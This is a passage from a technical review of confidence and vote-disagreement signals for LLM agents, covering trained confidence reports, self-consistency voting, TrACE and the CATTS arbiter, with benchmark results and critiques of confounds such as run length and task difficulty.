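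Even Damani's reward can fail in practice. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (*The Confidence Dichotomy*, 2026) used it to train small agents that search Wikipedia and report their confidence in a final answer. One agent's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 43.1% to 22.3%, while its AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.941. That AUROC is misleading, because an agent that gives up on a question can easily predict that it will fail. Xuan and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the reward giving 0 to both right and wrong answers when the agent reports zero confidence. They designed a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. With it, the agent answered 45.5% correctly and its AUROC was 0.699.

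Across three models and three sets of questions, the revised reward raised the AUROC by 0.055 to 0.099 compared with agents trained only to answer correctly. The gain is modest, but accuracy fell little or not at all. Since these agents learned to rate only their final answers, the result is more relevant to deciding whether to restart than to choosing which step to review.

### Scoring every step against the outcome

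Hathidara trained an agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to report confidence at every step. Following the prompt, the agent outputs an action and then a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the whole episode will succeed. When the episode ends, the training program scores each number against the outcome. Hathidara chose this target because a long task usually has many valid routes, which makes it hard to judge whether a single action was right.

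The first experiments used recorded runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. The program showed the model the history up to a given step and asked for the next action and a confidence score. It rewarded the model for matching the recorded action, using the right format and achieving a good Brier score, but the model never saw the consequences of its own actions.

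| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| AUROC after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| AUROC from step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| AUROC after training, with both removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence came from successful episodes about 4.3 times as often as an average step did. The exact confidence reward mattered little. On WebShop, six different ones gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, compared with 0.559 when Hathidara rewarded only the task. The improper rule $1-|c-Y|$, one of the six, gave 0.839. This is consistent with the theory, because an improper rule can distort confidence values while preserving most of their order.

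The third row of the table is the most important check on these results. Failed episodes tend to be longer, so late steps come mostly from failures, and a model can raise its AUROC just by reporting less confidence as the run gets longer. On ALFWorld and TextWorld, a formula that used only the step number and output length predicted the outcome better than the trained confidence did.

Hathidara then removed the part of the confidence that these two quantities could predict and measured the AUROC of the remainder. Before training, it was close to chance, at 0.534, 0.479 and 0.509, so training added something beyond tracking how long the run had lasted. On ALFWorld this gain was small and unstable. After 200 rounds of training, the full confidence still had an AUROC of 0.659, but the remainder's had dropped to 0.534, the same as before training. It recovered to 0.633 by round 300. The strong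 WebShop result is based on about 20 successful steps.

Hathidara also tested a simpler signal that requires no training: how widely the untrained model's probabilities were spread over possible next tokens. After the same correction for step number and length, this spread predicted the outcome with AUROCs of 0.707, 0.586 and 0.810. The trained confidence clearly beat it only on TextWorld. A builder who can retrain a model's weights can usually read its token probabilities too, so this comparison is worth making in any such project. The token signal has to come from the untrained model, because after training its AUROC fell to 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, which is worse than guessing.

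### Knowing the task is hard and knowing the attempt is failing

Task difficulty, like the step number, can make confidence look more informative than it is. An agent might make four attempts at an easy booking and succeed three times, then make four attempts at a hard one and succeed once. If it reports 0.75 throughout the easy attempts and 0.25 throughout the hard ones, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.75, but its confidence doesn't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same booking. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar problem with comparing several answers to one question.

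Task difficulty is useful for deciding which jobs to give the agent. For example, a builder could send the hard booking to a person before the agent starts. A reflection trigger, however, needs to interrupt an attempt that is going wrong and leave a sound one alone. If the morning trains are nearly full, an agent whose confidence reflects only task difficulty will report low confidence at every click, and the trigger will interrupt even correct actions. The same agent will report high confidence when there are plenty of seats, even if the calendar is on the wrong month. In the break-even formula, choosing hard tasks raises the failure rate $p$, but the repair rate $r$ may well be low if the agent can't do the task.

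To separate the effect of task difficulty from the ability to predict which attempts at a task will fail, Hathidara calculated the AUROC in several ways. The between-task version replaces each confidence with the task's average, so only difficulty can contribute. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which cancels difficulty. A stricter within-task version compares them only at the same step number. None of this is possible with one recorded run per game, so Hathidara trained the agent on live ALFWorld episodes, with six attempts at each task, and tested it on 128 new tasks.

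| | Untrained | Trained on format only | Trained on confidence, four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode success | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| AUROC, all steps | 0.740 | 0.754 | 0.742–0.799 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within tasks, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |

Over the first three steps, the step number predicts failure no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), so the improvement there reflects some real ability to foresee the outcome. All four trained variants improved significantly on the untrained agent. Of the 10% of these early steps with the highest confidence, 49% came from successful episodes before training and 56% to 66% after, depending on the variant. Training did not reduce task success.

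Training also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of this improvement came from the agents learning that success is rare, as their average confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful episodes, since failed episodes last longer.

The reward causes some of the remaining overconfidence. To keep confidence away from 0 and 1, Hathidara added a small bonus for values near the middle, $0.4c(1-c)$ in the basic variant. The expected reward is then highest at $c=(p+0.2)/1.4$ instead of $c=p$, so the optimal confidence is 0.14 even for a step with no chance of success. At the average success rate of 5.7%, the formula gives 0.18, close to the 0.16 the agent reported.

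Hathidara had named within-task early AUROC in advance as the main test, and no variant reliably improved it. The estimated changes between the untrained and trained agents ranged from −0.092 to −0.026, all within the range of chance. The stricter comparison at matching step numbers also showed no significant change. These estimates are rough because only 7 to 13 tasks had the required mix of successes and failures under both agents. One variant beat the format-only agent within tasks by 0.127, but on only five tasks.

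Training also improved the agent's first confidence report, which it gives before the environment has responded to any action. The report's AUROC rose from 0.562, which is close to uninformative, to between 0.642 and 0.700. Among attempts at the same task, however, the first report was still no better than chance. So the agent had learned to recognise from the opening description which tasks it tends to fail.

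The training method helps to explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the steps that report the least confidence get the highest reward, which pushes confidence down at every step of that task, including the first. The model learns that the task is hard, but has no successful attempt to compare with the failures. Hathidara concludes that getting better at predicting which attempts at the same task will fail requires training signals that contrast good attempts with bad ones.

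Even a mixed group gives only indirect information about which step went wrong. If the ticket agent books the wrong month, every click in that episode is labelled a failure, including the correct choice of cities before the mistake. No label marks the click on 12 as the mistake. With enough episodes, the model could still learn that histories containing an unchanged calendar usually end in failure, and its confidence would then drop at the right moment.

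In live TextWorld, success rose from 14.6% to 26.2% after training. On tasks that both versions of the agent sometimes solved, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over the full episode. The trained agent's within-task AUROC over the first three steps was only 0.506, roughly equal to guessing, up from 0.476, which is slightly worse than guessing. The format-only agent reached 0.517, and Hathidara does not attribute the gain to the confidence reward.

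Other tests leave open whether the method works for larger models or other tasks. With a 14-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, a difference that could be due to chance. On live WebShop, the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of episodes, too few to judge the method. Without training, larger models don't necessarily foresee failure. Li and colleagues tested agents with up to a trillion parameters on research questions, and the agents' confidence halfway through a run was still a weak guide to whether the run would succeed.

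### Learning to check when unsure

Training can also change how much a model reasons, without a separate trigger. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer each GSM8K training question ten times. They used the share of correct answers as the confidence label, so a question answered correctly seven times received a label of 70. They then trained each model to give this number after its answer. The training directly penalised only errors in the reported confidence, not errors in the reasoning or the answer.

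After training, a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters began to write phrases such as "let me double-check" when its confidence was low. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, found self-checking in 20% of the model's responses, compared with under 1.5% before training. Responses in the lowest confidence group became nearly five times as long. On new GSM8K questions, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and accuracy from 68.7% to 71.3%. On MATH-500, a harder set that the training did not include, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%. The smaller Qwen model gained only 1.4 points on MATH-500.

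Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random to test whether their content mattered. Accuracy was 2.1 points lower than with correct labels, which removed most of the gain on GSM8K, and responses were 49 tokens shorter on average. This suggests the model checks its work more because it has learned something about its own uncertainty, not just because it has practised writing numbers. The experiment does not show how training on the report changes the reasoning that comes before it. One plausible explanation is that the same weights produce both, so training that makes uncertainty easier to report may also make it affect the reasoning more.

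When the model had to state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. This agrees with the earlier evidence for asking for confidence after the action.

In a further test, Jang and colleagues did use an outside trigger. If the model's confidence was between 0 and 30, a second prompt told it to try a different approach. Accuracy rose by 56 percentage points in the lowest-confidence group of 16 questions and by 21 points in the group at 30. Across all four groups, this amounts to about 106 more correct answers on 226 questions. The model had probably got most of these questions wrong the first time, so a second attempt could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. The test also had no control in which the model simply answered again, and when Li and colleagues tried AUQ's trigger on ALFWorld, restarting alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

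Learned self-checking spares the builder from choosing a threshold but gives them less control. Some of Jang's low-confidence responses fell into long, repetitive loops, with no outside rule to stop them. The labels also have the same weakness as Hathidara's uniform groups. All ten answers to a question share one label, so the model learns how hard the question is instead of whether a particular answer is wrong. That may be enough to justify more thought on a mathematics problem, but it would not make an agent slow down when it meets the May calendar during an easy booking.

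Jang's experiments involved single questions, so they don't show whether an agent would learn to check its actions in the same way. Lin and colleagues describe more direct training, which rewards an agent for calling a tool when it is unsure and for answering at once when it is confident. An agent that has misread the calendar needs new information more than another round of its own reasoning, and a tool can provide it.

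## Disagreement among sampled actions

A vote-based trigger relies on how far several candidate actions for the same step agree, so it needs no confidence report. Its behaviour depends on how the program measures agreement and which actions it counts as the same.

### Counting the votes

Suppose the program samples $N$ candidate actions and $n(a)$ of them propose action $a$. That action's share of the vote is $p(a) = n(a)/N$, and the agreement share is the largest share that any action receives. If $p_1$ is the agreement share and $p_2$ is the runner-up's share, the margin $\Delta$ and the entropy $H$ are

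$$\Delta = p_1 - p_2, \qquad H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

Five votes can split in only seven ways.

| Vote split | Agreement share | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4-1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 3-2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3-1-1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 2-2-1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 2-1-1-1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.33 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.61 |

The measures rank 3-2 and 3-1-1 splits differently. The agreement share is the same for both, since the leading action has three votes in each. 3-2 is more doubtful by margin, because one changed vote would reverse the result, but 3-1-1 is more doubtful by entropy, because the votes are more scattered. A trigger that fires at margins below 0.3 would start reflection for 3-2 but not for 3-1-1, while a trigger that fires at entropies above 0.8 would do the opposite.

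In the calendar example, three sampled actions clicked 12, one clicked the arrow and one tried to type the date. Either minority action could have avoided the wrong month, but the margin counts only one of them against clicking 12. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, prefer entropy because it uses the whole distribution of votes. They sampled five answers per prompt from each of four models, using 130 prompts that covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and formatting instructions. Entropy separated right majority answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80, depending on the model. They consider the distinction between a unanimous vote and any disagreement the most informative, and every measure in the table captures it.

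Five votes give only a rough estimate of how likely the model is to propose each action. If it proposes the click on 12 with a probability of 0.7, all five samples will agree on that click about 17% of the time. The program would then detect no disagreement, even though the model has a 0.3 probability of proposing something else.

### From majority vote to trigger

The method comes from self-consistency, the majority vote that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 to improve answers to reasoning questions. Self-consistency draws the same number of samples for every question, even easy ones. In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues proposed a version that stops sampling once the answers agree, so questions with more disagreement get more samples.

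An agent's program can hold such a vote at every step. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, sampled ten candidate actions per step on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks. The vote was unanimous on about 40% of steps and widely spread on roughly half. Votes in failed runs had higher entropy and lower margins than those in successful runs, and the gap widened at later steps. Votes may therefore share a weakness of reported confidence, which is also less informative early in a run.

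### Which actions count as the same

Two proposals can differ in wording and still do the same thing. Suppose the five samples for the calendar are two clicks on 12 and three attempts to type the date, as "12 June", "June 12" and "12/06". If the program compares them as text, the split is 2-1-1-1 and the wrong click wins. If it merges the three typed dates, typing wins 3-2.

Simple rules can handle some of these cases. Arana and colleagues treat 26 and 26.00 as the same answer. Lee and colleagues use a language model to group typed text, search queries and final answers that mean the same thing, such as "N/A" and "Not found". The model compares two proposals only if they are the same type of action on the same page element, and its instructions are to keep them separate when in doubt. This is sensible because a wrong merge hides real disagreement. Merging "click on 12" with "type 12 June"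 because both choose the 12th, for example, would turn the original 3-1-1 split into 4-1.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of merging on 341 web tasks from a benchmark called GoBrowse.

| Candidates per step | Success without merging | Success with merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 81.8% | 82.1% |
| 32 | 80.1% | not reported |

Without merging equivalent actions, the agent solved 11 fewer tasks with 32 candidates per step than with one. Lee and colleagues attribute this to votes splitting among those actions, and conclude that merging restores the expected benefit of more samples. Their results support this only at eight candidates, where merging gained four tasks. At sixteen it gained one, and the agent still solved four fewer tasks than with a single candidate. Differences this small could be due to chance. In another set of GoBrowse runs,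 averaged over three repetitions, success stayed between 86.9% and 88.0% with one to twenty candidates.

The program also needs a rule for how much detail has to match. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran three models ten times on each task and compared the actions that different runs took from the same situation. It used the level of agreement to predict which tasks an agent would solve in at least half of its runs. The average AUROC was 0.811 when both the command and its details had to match, and 0.794 when only the command did. Details mattered most in ALFWorld, where 41 to 60% of steps were "go to", which is uninformative without a destination. In AppWorld, where the agents called between 173 and 227 different functions, matching the function name alone worked slightly better. If the ticket agent's program matched only the command, it would count a click on 12 and a click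 on the arrow as agreement.

### Drawing more samples after a disagreement

Drawing a fixed number of samples at every step wastes computation if the samples are unanimous at many steps. *Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026) proposes TrACE, which starts with two samples. It calculates the agreement share, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and final punctuation. If the share is at least 0.75, the agent carries out the leading action. Otherwise, TrACE draws one more sample at a time until the share reaches 0.75 or it reaches a limit of four samples in one version and eight in the other.

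The four-call version always uses either two calls or four. Two matching samples have a share of 1, so the program stops. Two different samples have a share of 0.5, so it draws a third. The third can match at most one of the earlier two, which gives a share of 2/3, still below 0.75, so the program must draw a fourth. If the first two samples disagree on a fraction $q$ of questions, the average number of calls is

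$$2(1-q) + 4q = 2 + 2q.$$

On 50 GSM8K questions the average was 2.68, so $q$ is 0.34, which corresponds to 17 questions. By the same reasoning, all thresholds above 2/3 produce the same behaviour. But Sethi reports that thresholds of 0.75 and 1.00 led to different numbers of calls, which doesn't fit the algorithm as the paper describes it.

Sethi used a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop processor. Besides GSM8K, the tests included 30 tasks in MiniHouse, Sethi's own text simulation of a house, with three runs of each task. The baselines were a greedy agent, which makes one call per step and takes the most probable output, and a plain majority vote.

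| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Calls per question | MiniHouse success | Calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 78% | 1.00 | 36.7% | 5.87 |
| Four votes | 82% | 4.00 | 36.7% | 24.67 |
| TrACE, up to four | 82% | 2.68 | 36.7% | 15.07 |
| Eight votes | 84% | 8.00 | 36.7% | 46.93 |
| TrACE, up to eight | 84% | 3.56 | 36.7% | 16.27 |

TrACE matched the plain vote with 33 to 65% fewer calls, but on GSM8K the full range of accuracies, from 78% to 84%, amounts to three questions. On the household tasks, no amount of sampling beat a single greedy call, so TrACE only avoided samples that the agent didn't need. An appendix, however, gives 37.8% for all the sampling methods, which would be one more success in 90 episodes than the greedy call.

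A stronger model gave a more favourable result. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 60 tasks of each kind. On the household tasks, the greedy agent succeeded 86.7% of the time, and the four-call version of TrACE succeeded 93.3% of the time using a little over twice as many calls. TrACE solved four tasks that the greedy agent failed, and failed none that the greedy agent solved. If each agent were equally likely to be the one that succeeded when their results differed, a split at least that uneven would occur 12.5% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. Taking five votes at every step raised the success rate to only 88.3% and used more than twice as many calls as TrACE.

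The follow-up also shows that a signal can identify failing episodes without helping to fix them. In a run with the small Qwen model, average agreement during an episode separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.914, yet TrACE solved the same 11 of 30 household tasks as the greedy agent. More votes from a model that usually proposes the wrong action tend to confirm that action, so the response to a split vote matters as much as detecting it. Lee and colleagues instead pass split votes to an arbiter, which can pick an action that few samples proposed.

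### Whether varied behaviour predicts failure

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports the largest test of disagreement as a warning sign. Four models each attempted 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, 8,000 runs in total. At each step, the agent could search for document titles, open a document or give its answer. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model used across its ten runs on the same question.

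Models were right 82 to 87% of the time when they used at most two sequences, but only 41 to 65% of the time when they used four or more. The gap was widest for Gemini 3 Pro (86.5% to 41.2%) and narrowest for Llama 3.1 70B (82.3% to 64.7%).

Hard questions could cause both the variation and the failures. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models and controlled for it. The correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy remained strong for Gemini, at −0.49, but was only −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta suggests that Claude answered so many questions correctly and consistently that there was little variation to measure. For three of the four models, most of the original correlation may reflect how hard the question is, which is less useful for deciding when to interrupt a particular run.

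A trigger also has to work from the proposals for the current step, not from ten complete runs, and Mehta's evidence for single steps is much weaker. Agreement at the second step predicted whether the majority answer would be right with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.60, close to guessing, even though Llama had already produced different actions on half of its questions by then.

The vote count also depends on the sampling settings. With the temperature set to 0.7, Gemini at first produced the same actions in over 99% of runs, because the service ignored the temperature until Mehta changed a second setting. Before that change, a vote-based trigger would almost never have fired, however uncertain the model was.

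Research on software repair suggests why agreement at a single step means so little. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) had agents propose 16 actions at each step and make four complete attempts at each task. Their models process each piece of text using a few of many internal subnetworks, and the team measured agreement by comparing which subnetworks were used. The results are therefore relevant to vote-based agreement but don't measure it directly.

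Actions proposed at the same step agreed about as much when the outcome was good as when it was bad. The most informative measure of agreement, which used only the least predictable parts of the text, ranked the better of two candidates higher 69% of the time when they were short, but only 52% when they were long. Between separate attempts, agreement ranked working patches above broken ones with an AUROC of 0.66. Choosing the patch whose text agreed most with the others solved 48.0% of tasks, compared with 44.9% for a random choice. The internal routes solved 48.2%, hardly more than text agreement.

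Chen and colleagues explain that proposals for the same step all rest on the same files and test results. Separate attempts may have examined different files, so a patch that several of them produce has more independent support. But a program can compare complete attempts only after they end, which is too late for the agent to reflect on a step.

### Votes compared with reported confidence

Voting takes much more computation than reported confidence, because the model has to process the page and the history again for every extra sample. In Lee and colleagues' tests on WebArena-Lite, moving from one candidate per step to five raised the average from 96,000 tokens per task to 460,000. The program can draw the samples in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

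It is less clear whether the extra sampling gives a better signal. Mehta asked three of the models to rate their confidence after each run and compared the ratings with agreement across five runs. Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison over ten runs. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on conversations in which an agent uses tools, including customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared one run with three further runs of the same task. All three studies measured how well the signals predicted whether the whole task would succeed.

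| Study | Runs per task | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | 5 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Ma and colleagues, simpler measures | 10 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.77 |
| Ma and colleagues, matched situations | 10 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | 4 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Agreement among sampled actions easily outperforms reported confidence in Mehta's study, but in Ma's it does so only when the program compares actions from matching situations. The tasks may explain part of the conflict. Reported confidence did best in ALFWorld (AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.89), where an agent can usually see whether it has reached its goal. A HotpotQA agent gets no such feedback on its answer.

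Both of the narrower wins for agreement have a caveat. Bouchard and Chauhan averaged the scores of the best measure for each pairing of model and dataset, choosing from four measures of action agreement but only two of self-assessment, so agreement had more chances to score well. In Ma and colleagues' study, failed ALFWorld runs were two to three times as long as successful ones. Longer runs are more likely to reach situations that no other run reaches, and the method scores those as zero agreement. Part of its success may therefore come from run length, which was a strong predictor in Hathidara's experiments and which Ma and colleagues did not test as a baseline.

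None of these studies measures both signals at the same steps and labels whether each action was right, as a builder choosing between the two triggers would want. The closest is a small test by Bouchard and Chauhan, who kept the transcript of an airline conversation fixed and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action. On 50 tasks, agreement among the new actions predicted the episode's success with an AUROC of at most 0.588. This fits Mehta's result for the second step and suggests that much of agreement's value comes from comparing how whole runs unfold.

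On single questions, it is hard to tell whether agreement among sampled answers or reported confidence is the better signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, against 0.21 for reported confidence. Reported confidence was better for choosing which questions to answer, but all the differences could have been due to chance. The confidence score was also an average of ten ratings, so it lost its usual advantage of needing less computation.

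The two triggers make different mistakes. Votes can split when several actions are equally good. When Qwen had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet in one ALFWorld task, five of its ten runs began by looking around and the other five went straight to a countertop. The vote margin was zero, but all ten runs succeeded. A vote-based trigger would have prompted unnecessary reflection, whereas an agent could reasonably have reported high confidence in either action. Reported confidence, however, may stay at 0.95 even when the model would choose a different action on a second try, which only sampling can reveal. The signals might therefore complement each other, but combining them did not improve Mehta's predictions for any of the three models.

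### When every sample makes the same mistake

If the agent buying train tickets tends to overlook the word "May", five samples may all propose clicking on 12. The agreement share and the margin are then 1, the entropy is 0, and the trigger does not fire. Researchers call this kind of mistake a self-consistent or shared error.

How often samples agree on a wrong action depends on how a model's errors are distributed across steps. Two agents could each choose the wrong action in 10% of their samples. If the first has an independent 10% chance of error in every sample at every step, five samples will all be wrong about once in 100,000 steps. If the second is always right at nine steps out of ten and always makes the same mistake at the tenth, its samples will all be wrong once in ten steps. Comparing five samples would therefore reveal nearly all of the first agent's errors but none of the second's.

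Real models fall somewhere in between. When Sethi tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 60 GSM8K questions, the four-call version of TrACE averaged exactly 2.00 calls because its first two samples agreed on every question, including the three it got wrong. In a separate check, Sethi drew three more samples for each of the four questions the greedy agent had answered incorrectly. On two of them, all three samples repeated the wrong answer.

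In Mehta's study, each model's answers were consistent but marked wrong on 5.5 to 10% of the questions. A few of these answers were right but worded differently from the answer key, which Mehta found explained about 30% of the cases among the hardest questions. Consistent errors made up 61% of Claude's mistakes but only 25% of Llama's, so a vote could catch a smaller share of the more consistent model's mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) similarly reports that self-consistent errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models get larger.

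Shared errors also limit how much voting helps. Self-consistency had improved accuracy on single questions by 5 to 17 percentage points, but a majority vote over three runs improved the results of Mehta's agents by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a mistaken course. On WebShop, Ma and colleagues found tasks that an agent failed in all ten runs while behaving very consistently, perhaps because every purchase follows the same routine of searching, clicking, choosing options and buying.

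Drawing more samples from the same prompt does not help when the model keeps misreading the same page. Rewording the prompt may not help either. Sethi tried three rewordings of each GSM8K question, and agreement was the same as with ordinary resampling on all 60 answers, although a fault in the answer-extraction program could have caused the match. *Too Consistent to Detect* tested a detector that drew on a second model, and it found more of the self-consistent errors than methods that used the original model alone.

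## Calling an arbiter when the votes are split

With a plain vote, the agent carries out the leading action whether the split is 9-1 or 5-3-2, even though half of the samples in a 5-3-2 split proposed something else. In February 2026, Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published an alternative called CATTS (Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling), which follows the vote when most samples agree and calls an arbiter when they don't. The "confidence" in the name means agreement among the votes, not a number the agent reports.

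### How the arbiter works

The program samples several candidate actions and merges equivalent ones into a numbered list. The arbiter is a separate call to the same model that proposed the actions. Its prompt contains the user's request, the agent's previous actions, a cleaned-up copy of the page's HTML and the list. The instructions are to prefer actions that make concrete progress, use visible and relevant parts of the page, and don't repeat something that has already failed. The arbiter writes its reasoning, picks a number from the list and gives a confidence from 0 to 1, which the published rule doesn't use.

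The arbiter can't propose an action of its own, so it can't correct a mistake that every sample makes. It also may not receive the vote counts for each action, which the paper's formula includes as an input but the published prompt doesn't list. Without them, the arbiter can't distinguish an action that nine samples proposed from one that a single sample proposed.

Whether the program calls the arbiter depends on an uncertainty score $U$, which is either the entropy $H$ or one minus the margin, $1-\Delta$. With a threshold $\tau$, the agent's action is

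$$a=\begin{cases}\text{the leading action} & \text{if } U\le\tau,\\ \text{the arbiter's choice} & \text{if } U>\tau.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the program draws ten samples at the rail site's calendar and uses the margin rule with a threshold of 0.5.

| | Strong majority | Split vote |
|---|---|---|
| Click on 12 | 9 votes | 5 votes |
| Click the arrow to the next month | 1 vote | 3 votes |
| Type the date | 0 votes | 2 votes |
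| Margin | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| One minus the margin | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision | click on 12 | call the arbiter |

The entropy rule gives the same decisions at this threshold, since the entropy is 0.33 for the strong majority and 1.03 for the split vote. In the split vote, the arbiter compares the three proposed actions with the page, where it could notice the word "May" and choose the arrow. With the strong majority, the program clicks on 12 and the agent books the wrong month, even though one sample had proposed the right action. CATTS skips the arbiter for a majority this large so that the arbiter can't overturn a correct vote, which means that a mistaken one also stands. This is worthwhile if large majorities are usually right.

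In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the program called the arbiter at roughly 40 to 60% of steps.

### Results on web tasks

The main experiments used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as both agent and arbiter, with five candidates per step. WebArena-Lite tasks take about 8 to 12 steps on average, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. The second benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 real websites. Its episodes average 17.4 steps, and a language model judges the outcome using screenshots.

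| Method | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% |
| CATTS, margin rule | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% |

Calling the arbiter at every step (constant arbitration) barely improved on the vote in WebArena-Lite. On Online-Mind2Web, it accounted for 7.2 of the 11.8 points that CATTS gained, so the arbiter mattered more there than the rule for when to call it.

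CATTS used 12% fewer tokens than a plain majority vote among five candidates, although it also drew five samples and made extra calls. This is probably because the agent made fewer mistakes and so needed fewer steps. The paper's summary gives a larger saving, up to 2.3 times fewer tokens, but that figure compares CATTS with a majority vote among ten candidates.

Lee and colleagues repeated the WebArena-Lite test with two other models, again with five candidates.

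| Model | Majority vote | Arbiter at every step | CATTS, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.2% (420,000 tokens) | 43.2% (415,000) | 44.0% (410,000) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 34.5% (525,000 tokens) | 35.8% (569,000) | 40.6% (544,000) |

The gain over the plain vote was only 1.8 points with Gemini, or about three tasks. With Qwen it was 6.1 points, slightly more than the 5.5 points with gpt-oss-120b, but CATTS used more tokens than the vote. The web tasks in GoBrowse are easier and left less room to improve. With gpt-oss-120b and ten candidates, the margin rule raised success from the vote's 88.0% to 90.4%.

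Using more compute for the arbiter was less effective. When several arbiter calls voted on each step in WebArena-Lite, the success rate rose to 44.6% with ten calls but fell to 42.0% with twenty, which used 1.4 million tokens per task. A more elaborate method, which repeatedly combined and rewrote the candidates, reached 43.6% with up to 80 model calls per step.

### Overriding a strong majority

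One WebArena-Lite task shows how an arbiter can do harm. The agent had to find the "Meat Substitutes" category on a grocery site. The category was further down the page, and nine of the ten samples proposed scrolling. The arbiter chose the remaining candidate, a click on "Pantry Staples". The click opened the wrong category and the run failed, while the agent that followed the vote completed the task. The arbiter's instructions may have contributed, because they favour concrete progress and visible elements, and scrolling provides neither. The vote margin was 0.8, so the margin rule with a threshold of 0.5 would have left the decision to the vote.

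To see how often this matters, Lee and colleagues examined 495 runs with constant arbitration, three for each of the 165 tasks, and looked for overrides at steps where the margin was above 0.7. These runs must have used more than five candidates, because with five votes only a unanimous result has a margin that large, and it leaves the arbiter no alternative to choose. With ten votes, the typical case is a 9-1 split. The published percentages imply the following numbers of runs.

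| Overrides of a strong majority | Runs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | 46.9% |
| One | 93 | 36.6% |
| Two or more | 27 | 29.6% |

Runs with at least one such override succeeded 35.0% of the time, 11.9 percentage points less than runs with none. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2.6% of the time, but they aren't quite independent because each task appears three times.

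Run length could produce the same pattern even if overrides were harmless. Each extra step allows another override, and failed runs tend to be longer, as several of the earlier experiments found. Suppose successful runs last 8 steps and failed runs 12, and the arbiter overrides a strong majority at 2.5% of steps without affecting the outcome. At the overall success rate of 44.0%, runs with an override would succeed 35.5% of the time and runs without one 46.5% of the time. This invented case almost reproduces the published gap. Success would also be lower in runs with two or more overrides, so the steady decline in the table isn't separate evidence of harm.

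Task difficulty could have a similar effect if an arbiter overrides more often on confusing pages, where the agent is likely to fail anyway. Lee and colleagues report that the pattern held in all five categories of website. This makes differences between sites a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out task difficulty, because a single site can have both easy and hard tasks.

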